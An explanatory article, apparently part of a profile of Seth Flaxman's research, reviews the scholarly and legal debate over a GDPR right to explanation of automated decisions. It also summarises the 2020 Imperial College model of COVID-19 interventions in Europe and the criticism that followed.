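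### From "will create" to "may effectively create"

The authors became more cautious about their central claim as they revised the paper. In July 2016 the abstract said that the law "will also create" a right to explanation. By August this had become "will also effectively create", and the 2017 version says "may also effectively create".

The legal basis changed too. According to Selbst and Powles's *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), the workshop version relied on Recital 71, a paragraph of the GDPR's preamble that mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves. The later version relied on Articles 13 and 14 instead.

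### The objection and the reply

The main objection came from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. They argued that the right people were discussing was a right to have a specific decision explained afterwards. They looked for it in three places in the GDPR and found it in none of them.

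Wachter and colleagues began with the safeguards in Article 22, which include human intervention and the chance to contest a decision but not an explanation, which is mentioned only in Recital 71. The European Parliament had proposed putting it in the article, but the final text left it in the recital. They took this as a sign that the legislators had deliberately made it non-binding, but allowed that a court might one day interpret the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires as including an explanation.

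Selbst and Powles agreed that Article 22 does not create the right by itself. They thought the drafting history proved little, because negotiators may drop a proposal when they can't agree on it or when another article already covers the point. Recital 71 could still guide the interpretation of the binding articles.

Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to provide this information when it collects the data, before it has made any decision, so Wachter and colleagues concluded that the organisation can only describe the system in general. Selbst and Powles replied that most machine learning models are deterministic once trained, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. They argued that a full explanation of the system, together with a person's data, therefore explains that person's result.

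An invented credit score illustrates their reply. A lender gives 2 points for each year at the same address and 5 for each year in the same job, and refuses anyone with fewer than 40 points. An applicant with 4 years at one address and 5 years in one job can calculate a score of 33 before applying and see that two more years in the job would be enough. The general explanation of the scoring system therefore also explains the specific decision. With a complex model, the lender can offer only a summary, such as which inputs matter most on average, and this may not help an unusual applicant understand the decision. Selbst and Powles accepted this limitation, but answered that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, so a summary that fails that applicant would not satisfy the law.

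Article 15 lets people ask for the same information as Articles 13 and 14, but at any time, including after a decision. Wachter and colleagues argued that the identical wording should have the same meaning in all three articles, and that the phrase "envisaged consequences" in the same sentence refers to the future. Courts and authorities had mostly read the similar right in the 1995 directive as covering only the general workings of a system, and had allowed companies to protect trade secrets. Selbst and Powles objected that the narrow reading of Articles 13 and 14 came from their timing, so it could not simply be applied to Article 15, which lacks that timing. The directive had also promised only "knowledge of the logic involved", and the GDPR added the word "meaningful".

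Selbst and Powles argued that Goodman and Flaxman had asserted a right to explanation without working out its basis, and that Wachter and colleagues had overreacted by defining the right narrowly and then announcing that it did not exist. They proposed that an explanation is good enough if the person can use it to exercise other rights, such as contesting the decision or bringing a discrimination claim.

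### The Court of Justice's answer in 2025

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. The agency told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and the score it showed her suggested her credit was very good. It refused to disclose more, citing trade secrets. A court in Vienna asked the EU's Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

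In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system works and of the result it reached about them. The judges reasoned that nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, and cited Recital 71 in support. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

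The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), sets out what would satisfy the law. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. It could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, for example that two more years in the job would have been enough for the applicant in the example above. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law must not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

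The judgment confirms Goodman and Flaxman's central claim, though their argument for it was incomplete. The Court found the right to an explanation in Article 15 and used Recital 71 to interpret it. The workshop version of their paper relied on the recital. The later version relied on the phrase "meaningful information" in Articles 13 and 14 but did not discuss the identical words in Article 15. The Court's reasoning is much closer to that of Selbst and Powles. Wachter and colleagues were correct that a recital does not create a right by itself, but the Court did not accept their view that Article 15 covers only the general workings of a system.

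Goodman and Flaxman's minimum standard, an account of how inputs relate to predictions, has also held up well because it is close to what the Court requires. Their warning of a complete overhaul has less support, since a company can keep a complicated model if it can explain individual results this way, although that may be difficult for some models. The case did not concern discrimination, so it did not test their claims about the dilemma over sensitive data or uncertainty bias.

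### The AI Act and the amendments of 2026

The right under the GDPR covers only decisions that are solely automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, even if a person makes the final decision. Anyone significantly affected who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

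The EU has been revising both laws. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement on changes to the AI Act on 7 May 2026. The agreement includes a timeline for the rules on high-risk systems, which matters for Article 86 because that article depends on the Act's definition of such systems. Parliament adopted its position at first reading on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

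The GDPR amendments have moved more slowly. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025, including a change to Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of the member states' first compromise text left the change out. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) that final talks could not start until Parliament agreed its own position.

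## The model of COVID-19 interventions in Europe

In March 2020, European governments closed schools, banned public events and ordered lockdowns, often within days of each other. Measures like these, which fight an epidemic without drugs or vaccines, are called non-pharmaceutical interventions. Flaxman was then at Imperial College London. Imperial's Report 13, published on 30 March, gave his team's first estimate of how well the measures were working. *Nature* received the paper the same day and published the revised version, *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020), online on 8 June.

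Flaxman is the first author and contributed equally with Swapnil Mishra, Axel Gandy and Samir Bhatt. The four designed the study together. The *Nature* version covers 11 countries with 375 million people and 128,928 reported deaths up to 4 May 2020, when Italy and Spain began to relax their lockdowns.

### From deaths back to infections

The team worked from deaths because case counts depended on how much each country tested, and most countries at first tested only severely ill or high-risk people. A technical description from April, *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020), gives the equations. In each country, the expected number of deaths on day t is

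d(t) = ifr × Σ c(τ) π(t − τ)

where the sum runs over all earlier days τ.

- c(τ) is the number of new infections on day τ, with or without symptoms.
- π(s) is the probability that a fatal infection leads to death s days later. The average delay is about 23 days: 5.1 from infection to symptoms and 17.8 from symptoms to death.
- ifr is the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die. The team took it from earlier research and adjusted it for each country's age structure and patterns of contact.

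If 1% of infections are fatal, 100 deaths imply about 10,000 infections, most of them several weeks earlier. Reported deaths vary around d(t) according to a negative binomial distribution, which allows more scatter than a Poisson distribution.

A renewal equation links each day's infections to earlier ones:

c(t) = S(t) × Rt × Σ c(τ) g(t − τ)

Here g(s) is the probability that a person who passes on the virus does so s days after catching it. The average delay is 6.5 days. S(t) is the share of the population that has not yet had the virus. Rt, the reproduction number, is the average number of people that each person infected at time t goes on to infect. When Rt is below 1, the epidemic shrinks. The equation is closely related to the Hawkes process that Loeffler and Flaxman used for shootings, with Rt in place of θ.

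The last equation connects Rt to government measures:

Rt = R₀ × exp(−Σ αₖIₖ(t) − βI*(t))

R₀ is the country's reproduction number before any measures. Iₖ(t) is 0 before measure k starts and 1 afterwards, so Rt changes only on the day a measure begins. If R₀ is 3.8, a measure with α = 1.66 cuts Rt by 81%, to 0.72. The measures are school closures, isolation of people who are ill, bans on public events, advice to keep a distance, and lockdown. A sixth term marks the start of government action, whichever measure came first.

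All 11 countries share the same α for each measure, so the model assumes that banning public events has the same relative effect in Norway as in Italy. R₀ differs by country, as does β, an extra effect that the team estimated with partial pooling. Estimates for countries with few deaths so far therefore draw on data from countries with earlier epidemics. I* marks the lockdown in the April version and the last measure each country introduced, usually the lockdown, in the *Nature* version.

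### Results up to 4 May 2020

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average Rt before any measures | 3.8 | 2.4 to 5.6 |
| Lowest Rt on 4 May (Norway) | 0.44 | 0.26 to 0.61 |
| Highest Rt on 4 May (Belgium) | 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
| Reduction in Rt from lockdown | 81% | 75% to 87% |
| Deaths averted by all measures | 3.1 million | 2.8 to 3.5 million |

On 4 May the average Rt across the 11 countries was 0.66, 82% below its starting level. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that 12 to 15 million people, or between 3.2% and 4.0% of the population, had caught the virus. The share ranged from 0.46% in Norway to 8% in Belgium, so no country was close to herd immunity.

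Other data supported several of these figures. A large antibody survey in Spain closely matched the model's estimate of infections there. Researchers using French hospital records put Rt at 0.67, compared with the model's 0.68, and Germany's public health institute reported 0.76, compared with the model's 0.71.

The number of deaths averted has no such check. The team calculated it by rerunning the epidemic with Rt fixed at its starting level and comparing the deaths. They called this scenario "illustrative only" because people would have changed their behaviour without government orders, which would have lowered Rt and prevented some of the deaths. But the scenario also ignores the extra deaths that would have followed if hospitals had run out of intensive care beds. The team still considered the estimate plausible. The scenario is extreme, though. At roughly one death per 100 infections,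 more than 3 million deaths by early May would mean that the virus had infected most of the 375 million people within a few months, while they went on living as normal.

### Can the data separate lockdown from the other measures?

The 81% figure for lockdown has been the most disputed result. Suppose a country bans public events on Monday and locks down on Wednesday, and Rt falls by 81% in total. The ban might have cut Rt by 50% and the lockdown by 62% of what remained, or the ban might have cut it by 5% and the lockdown by 80% of the rest. The two accounts differ in how fast infections grew on Monday and Tuesday, but the resulting deaths are spread over several weeks, which makes the difference hard to detect. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the data are enough to separate the effects of a model's parameters.

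Flaxman and colleagues said they could identify a separate effect for lockdown but acknowledged that they could not do so for the other measures. In December 2020, *Nature* published a comment by researchers who had rerun the public code and disagreed. They accepted that the measures had slowed the virus, but objected that the model attributed most of the fall in Rt to whichever measure came last, usually the lockdown.

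The critics used Sweden as a test case because it was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. Its last measure was a ban on public events. The model estimated that this ban cut Rt by 71% (95% credible interval 59% to 81%), while the same kind of ban cut it by an average of less than 2% in the other ten countries. The critics thought it unlikely that Sweden was the only country where banning events worked about as well as a lockdown.

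The critics then changed which Swedish measure counted as the last, and the large effect shifted to the new last measure. The choice was partly a matter of definition, because Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and different versions of the model had used different dates. The critics also pointed out that nobody can use such a model during an epidemic unless they know whether the latest measure will be the last.

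The model's prior favours a few large effects over several moderate ones. According to the formula in the April description, each measure has about a two-thirds chance of changing Rt by less than 5% and about a 7% chance of more than halving it. The prior also allows a measure to raise Rt by at most 0.8%, although Flaxman and colleagues say it expresses a belief that measures could equally increase or decrease Rt.

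Flaxman, Mishra, Gandy and Bhatt, with Neil Ferguson and J. Scott, responded in *Nature* in *Reply to: The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020). In the original paper, the team had already tested letting lockdown have a completely separate effect in each country, and the effects remained large everywhere. This makes it less likely that the result comes from forcing the same effect on every country, but it does not answer the objection about timing, because lockdown was still the last measure in most of them. In another test, the team fitted each measure on its own, and every one appeared to reduce Rt, as one would expect if the measures started too close together to separate their effects.

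### Were infections already falling?

Two other criticisms concern the assumption that Rt changes only when a government measure starts. In a commentary on *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) argued that this assumption forces the model to attribute any decline in Rt to those measures. They called the results artefacts of circular reasoning.

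Kuhbandner and Homburg supported this with the daily growth in British deaths. They allowed 23 days from infection to death, so the lockdown of 23 March should have affected deaths from about 15 April. By then the daily growth factor had fallen from 1.54 to 0.97, and it showed no visible break in mid-April. They concluded that the British lockdown was superfluous and ineffective.

The point about circularity is partly right, and Flaxman and colleagues had listed the assumption among the model's limitations. The argument from deaths is much weaker, because 23 days is only an average. The model's delays give a standard deviation of about nine days, so even a sudden drop in infections would slow the growth in deaths gradually, starting well before 15 April. Kuhbandner and Homburg also objected that Rt must fall as fewer people remain to be infected. The renewal equation already includes this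 effect through S(t), and because only about 5% of the British population had been infected by 4 May, the effect would have lowered transmission by only about 5%.

Simon Wood, a statistician at Edinburgh, made a more careful case in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021). He worked back from deaths to the dates of the fatal infections, assuming only that the number of infections changed smoothly over time, and allowed for uncertainty about the delay from infection to death. His results suggested that fatal infections in the UK were already falling before the first full day of lockdown, 24 March, and that they began to fall in Sweden only a day or two later.

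Wood then kept Flaxman's renewal equation but replaced the steps in Rt with a smooth curve. This version, fitted to deaths in English hospitals, also put Rt below 1 before lockdown. The original conclusion that British infections grew until the eve of lockdown therefore depended on modelling Rt in steps.

A smooth curve has the opposite weakness, since it can turn a sudden drop into a gradual one that starts too early. Wood tested this with simulated data in which infections doubled every three days until lockdown and then fell at once by 80%. The method placed the peak two to three days before lockdown, but the true peak was the day before. Wood corrected this error in the simulation by allowing abrupt changes around lockdown. With the real data, the adjustment moved the most likely peak only one day later, still before lockdown.

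This is good evidence that earlier measures and voluntary changes in behaviour had already caused much of the fall in transmission in Britain. Wood was clear that it is not proof. An unknown number of the people who died had caught the virus in hospital. They were already frail and may have died sooner after infection, which could shift the estimated dates. Wood also wrote that the analysis "in no way suggests" that lockdown had no effect, and Rt did fall further afterwards. Flaxman's team seems not to have published a formal reply to Wood or to Kuhbandner and Homburg.

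### Comparing the model with its rivals

Other researchers could test directly whether the problem lay in this particular model or in the data. In *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?*, Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) compared eight models, including their own version of Flaxman's, on data from 41 countries. They varied the data, the delays and other assumptions in more than 600 ways.

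The models differed most importantly in how they handled changes in transmission that no recorded measure explained. In Flaxman's model, Rt depends only on R₀ and the measures in force. Six of the other models multiply the growth in infections, or Rt itself, by a random factor each day, which Sharma and colleagues call transmission noise. One of these six otherwise keeps the structure of Flaxman's model. If people start staying at home before the government tells them to, a model with this noise can treat the change as unexplained, while a model without it has to fit the change by adjusting the effects of the measures.

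The team tested this by hiding one measure at a time and checking how much the estimates for the others changed. They also fitted the models without six countries, then tried to predict the epidemic in each using only its first 14 days of data. Models with transmission noise did better on both tests, so Sharma and colleagues dropped the two models without it, including Flaxman's, before comparing the measures.

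In the six remaining models, closing schools and universities together was usually among the most effective measures, and stay-at-home orders were among the least. This apparent reversal of Flaxman's result may reflect a difference in categories. Sharma and colleagues counted business closures separately, whereas Flaxman's model had no such category, so its lockdown effect could include business closures that happened at the same time.

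Sharma and colleagues also worked out what such estimates mean when a measure's effect depends on which others are in force. In a simplified version of one model, the estimate for a measure is the geometric mean of Rt over all the days and countries where it was active, divided by the mean that the model predicts for the same days without it. If Rt averaged 0.9 under stay-at-home orders and the model predicted 1.0 without them, the estimated reduction would be 10%. Since countries almost always had several other measures in place by then, this is the effect of adding a stay-at-home order to those measures. An order issued on its own could have had a much larger effect.

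### The second wave

Flaxman, Mishra and Bhatt then joined the same group to study the measures governments used when infections rose again in the autumn. *Nature Communications* published the results as *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19 in Europe* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021). The study distinguished 17 measures, compared with five in the 2020 paper, so it gave more detail about the kinds of closures and gathering limits governments were choosing between.

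Together, the measures reduced Rt by 66%, compared with about 80% in the spring. The effect of closing schools fell from about 35% to 10%, probably because people were still keeping their distance and schools had introduced safety rules, which left less transmission for a closure to prevent. These results count against the 2020 model's assumption that a measure's effect stays constant over time.

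### Later assessments of the first lockdowns

In December 2020, Brauner and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Science* that the large-scale measures were jointly effective, but that the effects of individual measures were still largely unknown. Later evidence has added some detail, but the individual effects remain hard to determine.

The broadest review is *Effectiveness of social distancing measures and lockdowns for reducing transmission of COVID-19* (Murphy, Lim and colleagues, 2023). Its authors include Bhatt and Christl Donnelly, who both worked on the 2020 paper. The review covers 151 studies of stay-at-home orders, of which 119 reported a substantial benefit. Most of the studies that measured Rt estimated a reduction of around 50%, though estimates ranged from 6% to 81%. One multi-country study estimated that the orders cut Rt by only 13% when businesses and schools were already closed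 and gatherings restricted. Murphy and colleagues rated most of the evidence as low or very low quality, because nearly all of it was observational and no place had used just one measure at a time.

In November 2025, the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic reported on government decisions. It concluded that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 "undoubtedly saved lives" (Dunton, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025). It also found that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. But earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary (Ireland, *Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes*, 2025).

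Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson objected in February 2026 that the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as fact. According to Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, the figure of 23,000 came from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial. Ferguson also co-authored the 2020 paper, so the figure is not independent support for it.

The paper's claim that Rt was below 1 in all 11 countries by early May has held up well. It agrees with estimates from other data and does not depend on which measure caused the fall. The conclusion that government measures together substantially reduced transmission also has broad support, including from the critics in *Nature*, although the model could not separate the effect of the measures from that of voluntary changes in behaviour. The estimate of 81% for lockdown alone has not held up. It is at the very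 top of the range in the 2023 review, and it depends on timing assumptions that other researchers relaxed with different results. Nobody can check the estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted, because it is not known how far people would have changed their behaviour without government orders.
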